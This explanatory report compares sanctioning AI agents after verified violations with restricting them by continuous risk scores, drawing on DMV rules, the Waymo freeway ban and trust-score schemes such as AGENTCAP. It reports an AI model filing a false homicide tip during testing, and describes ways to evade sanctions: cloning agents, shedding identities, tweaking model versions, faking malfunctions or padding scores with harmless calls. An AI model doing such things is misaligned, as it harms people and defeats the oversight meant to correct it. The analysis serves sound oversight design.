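# Sanctioning deployed AI agents: verified violations or continuous risk scores

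## What counts as sanctioning an AI agent, and what can trigger it?

A sanction on an AI agent is a restriction imposed on the agent, or on the person or organisation running it, because of what the agent has done or the danger it seems to pose. Platforms, banks and companies now have to decide when to impose sanctions because AI systems can act as well as answer questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), they make purchases, send emails and execute code, and when one of them causes harm, investigators have to work out which system did it and on whose authority. The two main approaches are to wait until somebody has established that the agent broke a stated requirement, or to keep estimating the agent's risk and restrict its access further as the estimate rises.

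A deployed AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on real systems through tools, accounts or payments, with limited human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents and sets four conditions of agency for inclusion. An agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer (the ability to change things on it), and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The requirement for a range of tasks is stricter than a discussion of sanctions needs, because an agent that only buys office supplies can still do damage.

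A sanction takes away access, and an agent's access has several parts. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let it log in. Tools are the functions it can call, such as sending a message or paying an invoice. Permissions determine what it may read and write, and a spending limit caps how much money it may commit. For example, a small firm's purchasing agent on an online supplier marketplace might be able to read catalogues, message suppliers and place orders of up to $5,000. The firm is the agent's operator, meaning the party that runs the agent and answers for it, and the marketplace would impose any sanction.

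### Choosing the target

Before the marketplace can restrict this agent, it has to decide what counts as "this agent". The obvious target is the running instance, the copy of the software now at work. Stopping that copy is the quickest way to halt damage in progress, but the firm can start another a minute later with the same instructions and credentials. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a household's AI assistant creates seventeen copies of itself to improve the wifi, and a cluster of small agents built on another model joins in. An AI somewhere in the chain uses a defence contractor's network without authorisation. When the FBI arrives three months later, the small agents no longer exist, so they cannot be suspended.

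An agent's identity, the registered account or credential that stays the same while instances come and go, lasts longer, so a record of past conduct can attach to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes proposals for digital identities that others can verify and for identifiers that mark single instances, but puts all of them at an early stage. An identity is of little use to an enforcer if the operator can easily replace it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that human accountability depends on "identity friction" and that AI agents have hardly any, because an agent under sanction could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as a business escapes its debts by reopening as a new company. Shedding a bad record this way is usually called whitewashing.

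The marketplace could instead bar the model version the agent runs on. This makes sense if the fault lies in the model, such as a tendency to misread currencies that would appear in any agent built on it. But nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so barring one version over one agent's misconduct could shut out many firms that had done nothing wrong. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that a developer whose "Model A" is under sanction might also evade the sanction by deploying a "Model A.1" with a 1% shift in its parameters and a clean reputation. Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new one.

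The last of the four, the operator, is usually the hardest to replace. A firm has a legal name and a bank account, and probably wants to stay on the marketplace. Wells Fargo moved toward holding operators responsible in November 2026, when it updated its online terms to tell customers that they answer for how their agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

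Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity. They think the law needs this link but that it soon proves insufficient. The owner may be out of reach or unable to pay, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision without spending more on surveillance than the agent is worth. So they also want "thick" identity, which identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, because a penalty on the wrong AI will not deter the one that misbehaved. They propose a kind of corporation that humans own and AIs run, with its own assets, which it can lose in court.

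How much of this the marketplace needs depends on the sanction's purpose. Containment prevents harm by removing the ability to cause it. The marketplace can do this by cutting off the credentials, without deciding what the agent is, provided the firm cannot easily get new ones. Deterrence prevents misconduct by making the actor expect a penalty it wants to avoid, so the sanction has to reach something that would change its behavior in response. For a purchasing agent, that is most likely the firm.

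### From a warning to a ban

Sanctions differ a good deal in how much access they remove. Applied to the purchasing agent, the range looks roughly like this:

| Sanction | What the purchasing agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Warning | Everything; the firm receives a notice and the marketplace keeps a record of it |
| Rate limit | Everything, but only so many messages or orders an hour |
| Lower spending limit | Read, send messages and place small orders, for example up to $1,000 |
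| Human approval | Read, send messages and prepare orders that a person at the firm must confirm |
| Read-only access | Read catalogues |
| Suspension | Nothing, for a fixed period or until a review |
| Ban | Nothing, permanently |

Idowu and colleagues, who write about collusion among AI agents, describe a similar range. The mildest sanction is a loss of points on a score. A platform can go further and revoke an agent's tools, close its communication channels, or practise "soft exclusion", in which the agent keeps working but deals with fewer counterparties under closer scrutiny. The most severe sanctions are temporary removal and permanent debarment. Idowu and colleagues also suggest that penalties could escalate after repeated violations, or when the platform is more confident that a violation occurred. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* discusses a financial option, requiring agents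 to have registered capital or insurance, which would compensate victims for damage but leave the agent's access unchanged.

A sanction affects an agent's later requests, because of the agent's record or what the marketplace expects from it, whereas refusing a single action affects only that action. If the marketplace's checkout rejects every order above $5,000, an order for $6,200 fails and the next one, for $300, goes through as usual. The software checks each order without evaluating the agent that sent it. A wrongful refusal loses the firm one order, while a wrongful suspension may lose it every order for a month. Refusals can still lead to a sanction, since a platform can treat a string of them as evidence of a violation or let them raise a score.

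### The two triggers

A violation is verified when a decision-maker has found, based on evidence, that a stated requirement was breached. Adjudication means deciding whether the breach happened and who is responsible, and an employee checking an order log can do it as well as a court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sketches a version for agents that deal with one another. An agent that observes a breach reports it. Once someone has verified the breach, each counterparty narrows the offending agent's standing in proportion and restores it after a remedy. The effects fall on the legal person behind the agent.

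A risk score is a number, updated from many signals, that estimates how likely or how harmful future misconduct is. A trust score reverses the scale, so a high number is good. The restriction takes effect when the score crosses a set threshold. Idowu and colleagues mention a scheme of this kind, in which a platform keeps a trust score for each agent based on its past compliance, and agents with low scores are less likely to get high-value transactions. When they define sanctions in human affairs, they also describe penalties that follow once collusion is "detected and established", so one proposal can include both triggers.

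Suppose the purchasing agent places a $6,200 order one week and, on Thursday of that week, sends suppliers 900 messages instead of its usual 40 or so a day. The order goes through because the checkout software does not enforce the $5,000 limit, which is a term of the firm's registration.

A marketplace that acts only on verified violations would investigate the order. It would check that the limit was $5,000 that day, that the firm's owner had not arranged an exception, and that the agent, not a thief using its credentials, placed the order. If so, the marketplace would apply whatever its terms prescribe, perhaps a warning for a first breach or a $1,000 limit for a month. It would not penalize the burst of 900 messages, however odd they look, because no term caps the number of messages. During the investigation, the agent can keep buying unless the marketplace has the power to impose an interim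 restriction, a temporary limit that comes before any finding.

A marketplace that scores its agents would feed both events into the score. The order raises it a little and the burst raises it a lot. If the score passes the threshold, the agent drops to read-only access within minutes, and nobody has to ask whether the owner approved the purchase. If the next few days look normal, the score drifts back down and access returns, again without anyone deciding what happened.

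On the Thursday, neither marketplace has the facts to know which response will turn out better. If the firm was collecting quotes before its busy season and the owner had cleared the big order with the marketplace, the read-only restriction is a false positive, a restriction on an agent that did not deserve it. If someone had hijacked the agent to send suppliers fake invoices, the marketplace that is still checking the order has a false negative, a harmful agent that nobody has restricted.

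An agent can "deserve" a restriction because it broke its limit, even if it is very unlikely to do so again, or because it is dangerous, even if it has broken nothing. The first standard fits sanctions for past breaches, and the second fits sanctions based on predicted harm. The same restriction can be correct by one standard and a false positive by the other, so a comparison of error rates means little until its author picks a standard.

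The number of mistakes also depends on the base rate, the share of agents that are harmful in a given period. If the marketplace hosts 1,000 agents and 10 of them are harmful this month, the base rate is 1%. A method that wrongly flags even a small share of the 990 harmless agents can then restrict more harmless agents than harmful ones.

### Excluding every agent

A platform can avoid both triggers by keeping all agents out, whatever they have done. Several of the largest US banks did more or less this in October 2026. Within one week, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Authorised connectors could still read balances. According to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), Citi does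 not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts at all, Bank of America will keep its limits until it has worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises, and JPMorgan will keep outside agents away until its own protective tools are ready.

These restrictions did not depend on findings about particular agents. Morgan Stanley also blocked third-party agents, though its spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Other banks may have seen more. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the Axios report, cites unnamed people who said that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. But Mills also said, in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that many of the cases would just be customers giving an unvetted agent their username or password, against the bank's terms of service. A banking industry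 source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* said that a bank cannot call a transaction unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. An adjudicator reviewing those cases would often find that only the customer had committed a breach.

The banks had a practical reason for excluding agents so broadly. Mills reported that many of them cannot tell whether an agent's activity in an account is what the user asked for, and one executive described struggling even to tell agents apart. A bank that cannot tell agents apart cannot attach a finding or a score to a particular one. The banks also had a commercial reason. Albu cites a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that AI assistants could move idle cash into accounts that pay more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn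 no interest, and paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. The security worries may still be valid, but outsiders have trouble judging how much each motive counted, because a bank that excludes all agents never has to produce evidence about any of them.

Exclusion produces the most extreme split of errors. On the marketplace with 1,000 agents, it would leave no false negatives and produce 990 false positives, assuming the marketplace could recognise every agent, which is doubtful when an agent logs in with a person's password. Under the banks' policy, the small firm's agent could only have read catalogues, so neither the $6,200 order nor any of the ordinary ones would have gone through. But Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks are letting agents in.

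## How does sanctioning after a verified violation work?

A platform that gives AI agents access, as some smaller banks now do, needs a way to withdraw it from those that misbehave. Courts and licensing agencies have long waited for a verified violation before imposing a penalty, so most steps in the process are familiar from outside AI. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulations for driverless cars are a good guide to these steps because they already apply to machines that act with nobody at the controls.

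### From the rule to the penalty

The process starts with a published list of prohibited acts, which someone has to write before anything has gone wrong. For the small firm's purchasing agent from the previous section, the marketplace might prohibit exceeding the registered spending limit, using another firm's credentials, and invoicing for goods that do not exist. The firm can then configure its agent to comply, and the marketplace cannot invent an offence after an event it dislikes.

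Next, someone has to notice a breach. A counterparty may complain, software may flag an order, or staff may find the problem in an audit. Since July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which at this stage is only an allegation. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent because the driving looked dangerous.

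An investigator needs unaltered records to test the allegation. The California rules require a driverless car to store its sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the data must be kept for three years. A comparable record for the purchasing agent would include its instructions, each tool call, the credential it used, the model version and the spending limit in force that day. The marketplace would want its own copy, since a firm that holds the only log can edit it.

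The investigator then has to attribute the act to an agent and an operator. The police notice must give the car's licence plate and confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged, which rules out a human driver. The investigator can trace the permit holder from the plate. Agents have no plates, and *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. A marketplace can partly solve this problem by admitting only registered accounts, but it must still work out whether a thief was using the account.

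The standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the marketplace's investigator thinks it 70% likely that the agent placed the $6,200 order and 30% likely that somebody using its stolen credentials did. That meets the civil standard but falls far short of the criminal one. A stricter standard protects more innocent firms but lets more real breaches go unpunished, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a ban than for a warning.

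A proportionate penalty removes access roughly in line with the seriousness of the breach, preferably the access that the agent misused. The California DMV, for example, can reduce the number of cars a company runs, limit their areas, road types or hours, or require a person in the car. These intermediate measures are new, according to the DMV's marked-up text of the regulations. The older version allowed the DMV only to suspend or revoke a permit, and a regulator with no milder option may hesitate to act on a modest breach.

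The last step is lifting the sanction. A California manufacturer can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must lift it once satisfied. The purchasing agent's owner could do something similar by putting a hard $5,000 cap in the firm's payment software and showing the marketplace that a larger test order fails. A fixed one-month suspension gives the firm less reason to fix the problem, because access returns either way.

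### A ladder of sanctions for agents

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, adapts this process to AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, somewhat as volunteers maintain Wikipedia. Agents propose entries, review one another's proposals and dispute entries that look wrong. Sanctions for violating the rules escalate from a warning to a rate limit, then to suspension of privileges and eventually a ban.

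The ladder of penalties comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Ostrom found that communities with lasting arrangements tended to punish a first offence lightly and repeated or serious offences more heavily. A light first penalty does little harm to someone who made an honest mistake, and it reminds everyone else that somebody is watching.

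Johnson gives content violations a low weight and coordination violations and abuse of the system a high one. In a made-up example, a content violation adds one point, a coordination violation adds five, and points expire after 90 days. An agent receives a warning at one point, a rate limit at three, a suspension at six and a ban at twelve. An agent that posts one bad entry every 60 days never holds more than two points, so it only receives warnings. An agent that rigs votes with others is rate-limited after the first offence, suspended after the second and banned after the third, if all three fall within 90 days. Johnson wants a window wide enough that a few sporadic errors are unlikely to lead to harsher sanctions. In this example, that depends on both the weights and how quickly points expire.

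The running total resembles a risk score, but only an established violation can raise it. Odd behavior that breaks no rule adds nothing. (A sanction does also lower the agent's separate reputation score in Johnson's protocol, which affects how much its votes count.)

Ostrom's fishers remembered their fines and had to face their neighbours afterwards. Many AI agents keep no memory between interactions, so a sanctioned agent may not know about the sanction the next time it acts. Johnson therefore makes the platform's software enforce every restriction, whatever the agent remembers, and lets agents and operators look up their current status. The visible steps of the ladder may deter agents that remember them and operators who pay attention. The ladder also contains damage when nobody learns from it, because a rate limit still slows the agent down. At the higher steps, the platform also notifies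 the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

Some agents break rules because they are malfunctioning. Johnson proposes quarantining them, which means reducing their voting weight and moving their contributions to a low-priority queue without counting the episode as a violation. The platform would distinguish malfunctions from attacks by the pattern of errors. Random errors, such as malformed or duplicate submissions, suggest a bug, while errors that consistently favour bad entries suggest an attack. This seems sensible, but an attacker who knows the test could add random errors to look broken. Doing so would be less useful because quarantine has a time limit, after which an unrepaired agent moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions.

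How well any of this works is unknown. Johnson simulated 100 agents to test the voting rules, but the simulation never exercised the sanctions.

### Sanctions by counterparties

Johnson's ladder needs a platform that controls everyone's access, but agents that trade across many companies have no such platform. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry for that situation, which ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. Each registered system would operate under a "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms that software evaluates as the agent acts. The terms can include a clause that applies the relevant legislation and court decisions as they stood at the time of the act. In principle, then, much of the list of prohibited acts exists before a breach occurs, as does the attribution to legal persons.

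After a verified breach, each counterparty can restrict its dealings with the offender until it sees a remedy. If the purchasing agent had 40 suppliers, one might ask for payment in advance, another might cap orders at $1,000, and a third might carry on as before. Each supplier would control its own exposure, and none would need authority over the firm. For more serious cases, the architecture also includes revocation, which ends the agent's authority to act.

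The main difficulty is that 40 responses, each proportionate on its own, can add up to an excessive penalty. If every supplier makes the same modest cut, the firm may be unable to stock its shelves over a single $6,200 order, and no one in the scheme is responsible for the total. Restoration could also be uneven, with some suppliers acting on the remedy the same day and others taking weeks. A central ladder avoids the excessive total because one decision-maker sets the whole penalty. Verification also matters more when dozens of companies act on the same finding, particularly if the agent that reported the breach works for a competitor. The paper lists participants outside the framework among its limits and empirical validation among its open questions, so the scheme is still untested.

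### California's restriction on Waymo

Regulators have already used a version of this approach on machines that act with little human direction. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

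The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after the first incident, and the order became public on 17 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said the department had determined that the freeway operations posed an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". He added that the traffic break incident had contributed to the order, and that both incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incursions on 18 May.

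The DMV's regulations also use imminent hazard as the test for restricting a permit immediately. For most other grounds, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice. A company under an immediate restriction can request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, and it told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

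The company disputes how serious the incidents were. It said nobody was hurt and nothing collided on Route 101, and called the episodes "largely isolated". It also cites its own analysis, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across all their driverless miles.

The 82% figure and the DMV's finding can both be right. The figure is an average over every kind of road, and Waymo only began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. A car can be much safer than a human driver on most trips and still fail to recognise a closed lane with workers in it, and the average would barely change until a worker was hit. But if Waymo's cars do crash less on freeways too, keeping them off could cause some injuries, because some passengers will ride with human drivers instead. The DMV limited that risk by restricting only the type of road where the incidents happened.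 A statewide suspension would have been hard to justify given the 82% figure.

The restriction stays in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. The department has reason to be demanding. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and later resumed service. Its cars then drove into another closure, so any evidence that supported the return to service had not shown that the problem was fixed.

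The case does not fit the verified-violation approach perfectly. The DMV relied on specific incidents, but it applied a legal test about future danger and acted before any hearing. The case is still closer to a verified violation than to a risk score, because Waymo knows which events led to the restriction and what it has to prove to end it.

### When detection takes months

The DMV acted within a week partly because the incidents happened on public roads, and one was on video. An agent's misconduct online can be much harder to see. Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was written as a witness's recollection of seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to generate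 and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, but started with cybersecurity tests and left scenarios it considered lower-risk until last. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had notified them as soon as its technical review was complete.

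A sanction that depends on a finding cannot come before the violation is detected. In this case, the police had the tip but no sign that an AI had written it, while Anthropic had the transcript but had not read it. If detection is slow, the evidence may also be gone. A marketplace that deletes its logs after 60 days could not investigate a breach it discovers on day 72.

Defenders of verified violations can fairly reply that adjudication took up none of those 72 days, since Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip. A risk score would have needed the same transcripts, and a short message in a web form might not have raised the score much. Still, software that scores activity as it happens would at least have had a chance of stopping the test in July. The other nine days are easier to fix, because a reporting deadline like California's 72 hours for police notices would have required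 Anthropic to tell the police by 1 October.

When an investigation is slow, an interim restriction can limit the damage. Johnson lets any agent file an urgent report about content that is manifestly illegal or immediately harmful. A designated reviewer quickly assesses the report and, if it is credible, hides the content during the full review. To discourage false alarms, an agent whose urgent report proves unfounded loses more reputation than it would for a frivolous ordinary dispute. The drawback, as in the Waymo case, is that the restriction comes before anyone has fully tested the evidence.

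### Harms nobody listed, and near misses

Anthropic had told Claude not to buy anything, open or log in to an account, type in personal details or "submit anything destructive". But Anthropic acknowledged in its report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". An adjudicator would have to decide whether a false witness statement counts as destructive. It plausibly does, since it could send detectives after the wrong person, but someone reading the instructions beforehand might well have thought of deleted files instead.

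Anthropic could add false statements to the list, but that would only cover future cases, not this one. The usual remedy is to add a general clause to the specific prohibitions. For example, the DMV can revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the regulations don't define this phrase. A general clause can cover harms that nobody foresaw, but it gives operators less warning of what will get them sanctioned, which weakens one of the main arguments for waiting for a violation before imposing sanctions.

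Even a general clause will miss some harm if the process judges only conduct. Johnson acknowledges that the knowledge base protocol cannot detect hallucinations (false statements that a model produces with confidence), because the agent that submits one has followed every procedure. Other agents may then cite the false entry as a validated source. Peer review might catch the error, but there would be no violation to sanction.

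A process that waits for violations can overlook near misses. Suppose the purchasing agent drafts a $40,000 order, reaches the payment page and cancels. The marketplace would be unwise to ignore this, but the agent has broken no spending limit, so there is no violation to act on unless a rule prohibits the dangerous step itself.

Rule-writers can prohibit conduct that comes before any harm. Waymo's cars hit nobody on Route 101, but the DMV could act because its concern was the incursions themselves. Similarly, the marketplace could prohibit preparing an order above the limit as well as placing one. However, the earlier the prohibited step, the more harmless conduct the rule covers, since an agent may draft a large order only to compare delivery costs.

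Records can also be more complete for events that end in harm. California's requirement to store 30 seconds of sensor data applies to collisions, so a car that narrowly misses a worker does not trigger it. The regulations partly make up for this by letting the DMV request information about an incident after a credible report from the public, including one posted on a publicly accessible platform. But if nobody sees or films a near miss, there may be no record of it outside the company.

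### The cost of review

Investigating every suspicious event takes a lot of time. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet by mistake and found four such models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Reading every transcript at one minute each would have taken about 8 million hours, or a year's work for 4,000 people. At that volume, software has to choose which transcripts people read. It may well rank them by how suspicious they look, which is a kind of risk score, but a high rank leads only to a review, not a restriction.

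The filter also limits how many violations staff can find. If the marketplace's 1,000 agents each send 40 messages a day and software flags one message in 200, staff have 200 cases to review daily. At half an hour each, that takes 100 hours, or 12 to 13 full-time reviewers. With two reviewers, the marketplace would have to flag about a sixth as many messages or let a backlog build up, and some breaches would go unexamined. Reviewers will also make mistakes, and more of them if they have to hurry.

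Johnson tries to limit the work involved by reserving formal review mainly for contested or sensitive cases. By default, a proposed entry becomes active if no agent objects within a few hours. An objection triggers a formal vote, and a highly sensitive topic can trigger one too. To prevent a flood of disputes, the protocol limits how many each agent can file in a given period and reduces the reputation of agents that file frivolous ones. This should keep the routine workload low, as long as agents object to the right entries. A harmful entry on an ordinary topic becomes active without formal review if no agent notices it.

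California puts much of the burden on the companies. A manufacturer must forward police notices, answer the DMV's questions, and, to get a restriction lifted, supply data showing that the problem is fixed. This is probably efficient, because the company usually has the best records and the strongest reason to finish quickly. But the work is easier for Waymo than it would be for a small firm with one AI purchasing agent. Such a firm might find that proving a repair costs more than the access is worth.

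## How does sanctioning by a continuous risk score work?

A small firm that cannot afford to prove a repair may do better under a risk score, because access can return without that proof. Scoring is also cheap enough to apply to thousands of agents at once. But the designers must choose many numbers in advance, and those numbers determine which agents lose access.

### The parts of a score

A risk score is calculated from signals, which are measurable events that the designers think are associated with misconduct. For the small firm's purchasing agent, the marketplace might count messages per day, failed logins, orders to unfamiliar suppliers and orders above the spending limit. Many signals are useful only when compared with a baseline, which is the agent's own normal behavior. The 900 messages that were a burst for this agent might be a normal daily total for a wholesaler's agent.

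Each signal has a weight, which sets how far it moves the score, and an update formula turns the weighted signals into a new score. Most formulas also let the score recover with time or good conduct. Without recovery, an agent that ran long enough would lose access through small errors alone.

The designers then pick thresholds and attach a restriction to each. Access changes in steps even if the score moves smoothly, so two agents with scores of 69 and 71 can have quite different permissions.

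### AGENTCAP's trust score

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system with few enough parameters to follow by hand. The software sits between an AI agent and its tools, checks every tool call against a written policy and, if the call passes, issues a signed permission that soon expires. In the paper's banking example, a permission to send money covers one call and lasts 30 seconds.

AGENTCAP also keeps a trust score, *t*, for each agent. The score runs from 0 to 1 and changes after each outcome:

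- After a normal outcome, *t* becomes *t* + *r*(1 − *t*).
- After an anomalous outcome, *t* becomes *t*(1 − *d*).

By default, an agent's trust score starts at 0.8, a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the current score and 1 (recovery rate *r* = 0.01), and an anomaly removes 30% of the score (decay rate *d* = 0.3). One normal outcome therefore raises trust from 0.8 to 0.802, while one anomaly cuts it to 0.560. A second anomaly in a row brings it to 0.392, and the agent loses write access. A third brings it to 0.274, below the isolation threshold of 0.3, so AGENTCAP revokes all the agent's permissions and refuses new ones.

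An anomaly is either a request that AGENTCAP denies or a completed call that the host system labels anomalous. Whoever deploys the software has to supply those labels, and the way they count anomalies can greatly change the penalty. Suppose the purchasing agent has a score of 0.8 at the start of the Thursday when it sends 900 messages. If the marketplace labels the whole burst as one anomaly, the agent loses 30% of its trust and can still place orders. If the marketplace labels each message after the usual 40 as a separate anomaly, AGENTCAP isolates the agent at the 43rd message.

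Because denials count as anomalies, one mistake can also lead to an agent's isolation. The banking policy requires a trust score of at least 0.8 to send money, and agents start at exactly 0.8. One early anomaly lowers the score to 0.560, so AGENTCAP would deny the next payment even if the user had asked for it. That denial lowers trust to 0.392. If the agent tries the payment again, trust falls to 0.274 and AGENTCAP isolates it, just as it would after three attacks. An isolated agent can't regain trust, because it can no longer make the calls that would count as normal.

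Harmless agents do run into denials. Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a large set of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, AGENTCAP cut the share of successful attacks from 33% to zero. When no attack was under way, it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 7.2 percentage points, or about seven tasks. Suresh and Gao attribute this drop to strict checks, which reject a call if, for example, the agent has skipped a required earlier step. These results mainly test the checks on single calls, so they provide little evidence about whether the trust score picks out the right agents.

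### How many anomalies the score tolerates

Recovery is much slower than decay. When an anomaly lowers an agent's score from 0.80 to 0.56, the gap between the score and 1 grows from 0.20 to 0.44. Each normal outcome shrinks that gap by 1%, so the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.80 (the smallest n for which 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20).

AGENTCAP therefore tolerates some rate of anomalies indefinitely. An agent with one anomaly in every 80 outcomes, evenly spaced, recovers to a score of 0.8 each time, never drops below 0.56 and never loses general write access. To avoid isolation, an agent needs only 21 normal outcomes between anomalies, an anomaly rate of about 4.5%, as long as it doesn't request anything its lower score rules out. That rate results from *r*, *d* and the isolation threshold, so nobody has to decide that it is acceptable.

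At a rate of one anomaly in 80 tool calls, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day produces about 12 anomalies a day. The formula takes off 30% whether these are malformed requests, which would be fine, or fake invoices, which would be terrible.

AGENTCAP's recovery also depends on the number of outcomes, regardless of how long they take. The purchasing agent could cancel an anomaly's effect on its score in a few minutes by looking up 79 catalogue pages, while an agent that makes one call a day would need 11 weeks. An operator who knows the formula could have an agent make harmless calls just to raise its score.

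How evenly anomalies are spaced also matters. An honest agent that makes errors at random, at an average rate of one in 80, will eventually make several close together and be isolated, whereas a deliberate attacker can wait between attempts. The formula does limit how much an attacker gains from a long period of good behavior. Trust can never exceed 1, and four anomalies in a row reduce it from just below 1 to 0.24, so a perfect record allows an agent only one more anomaly than a new agent gets.

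Suresh and Gao varied the starting score, the two rates and the two thresholds one at a time, for 23 configurations in all. The agent was isolated after one to ten anomalies, depending on the configuration. Changing the decay rate alone can produce that whole range, since an agent's score falls from 0.8 to below 0.3 after ten anomalies with *d* = 0.1 and after one with *d* = 0.7.

Each trial also included a legitimate request, and AGENTCAP approved it every time. This is only mildly reassuring, since there were just 23 such requests and the agents misbehaved repeatedly. A better test of wrongful restrictions would follow, over thousands of calls, harmless agents that make occasional mistakes. Without such a test, it's hard to say whether 0.3 is a better decay rate than 0.1.

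### A penalty score for telecom networks

Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, add up penalties instead of multiplying. The three work at Ericsson, which makes telecom equipment. They score the tools that AI agents call, such as a program that recommends antenna settings, but the same arithmetic could score agents. A tool starts at 100 points and loses a weighted sum of penalties:

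score = max(0, 100 − Σ *wᵢpᵢ*)

Each penalty *pᵢ* runs from 0 to 100, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. Two penalties measure how far the tool's recommendations drift from an approved baseline and how often they are inconsistent. A third measures how much network performance worsened after the tool's changes. The fourth applies if the tool touched equipment outside its permitted scope, and the fifth reflects recent anomalies, which count for less as they age.

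In their example, a faulty update makes the antenna program's recommendations drift. The drift penalty is 60 and its weight is 0.3, so the program loses 18 points and stands at 82. Worse network performance costs it another 10 points and an anomaly costs 3, which leaves 69. The default thresholds work as follows:

| Score | Minimum wait | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | None | Closer monitoring, with no loss of access |
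| Below 50 | 24 hours under closer monitoring | Read-only access |
| Below 20 | 4 hours with read-only access | No access |

To leave closer monitoring, a tool needs 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80. This threshold is 10 points higher than the one for entering, which keeps a tool from repeatedly moving in and out of monitoring as its score fluctuates around 70. By default, a tool that has lost access needs an operator's approval to get any of it back.

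Sharma and colleagues chose a sum because it is easy to explain. An operator who sees a score of 69 can list the penalties that account for the 31 missing points. But a sum can count the same fault twice if one bad change both drifts from the baseline and slows the network. Their system therefore applies only the larger penalty when two signals come from the same action within 60 seconds. If that rule had applied in the example, the program would have lost 18 points for drift and performance together, instead of 28. Its score would have been 79, which is high enough to avoid closer monitoring.

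The weighted sum also prevents any single signal from triggering closer monitoring, which begins only below a score of 70. Drift has the largest weight, 0.3, so even the worst possible drift leaves a score of 70. Reaching outside the permitted scope is probably the clearest breach on the list, but it subtracts only 15 points, so a tool that does nothing else wrong keeps a score of 85 and full access. An investigator looking for verified violations would start with that breach.

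The waiting times are another big difference from AGENTCAP, which could isolate an agent within seconds. If a trusted tool's score suddenly drops from 80 to 20, the tool still passes through the levels one at a time, so it can keep changing network settings for at least 24 hours unless an operator intervenes. Sharma and colleagues accept the delay because a brief fault during planned maintenance can look like misconduct, and the score may recover within the 24 hours. The delay is reasonable for a slow drift in antenna settings but would be a poor choice for an agent that can send payments.

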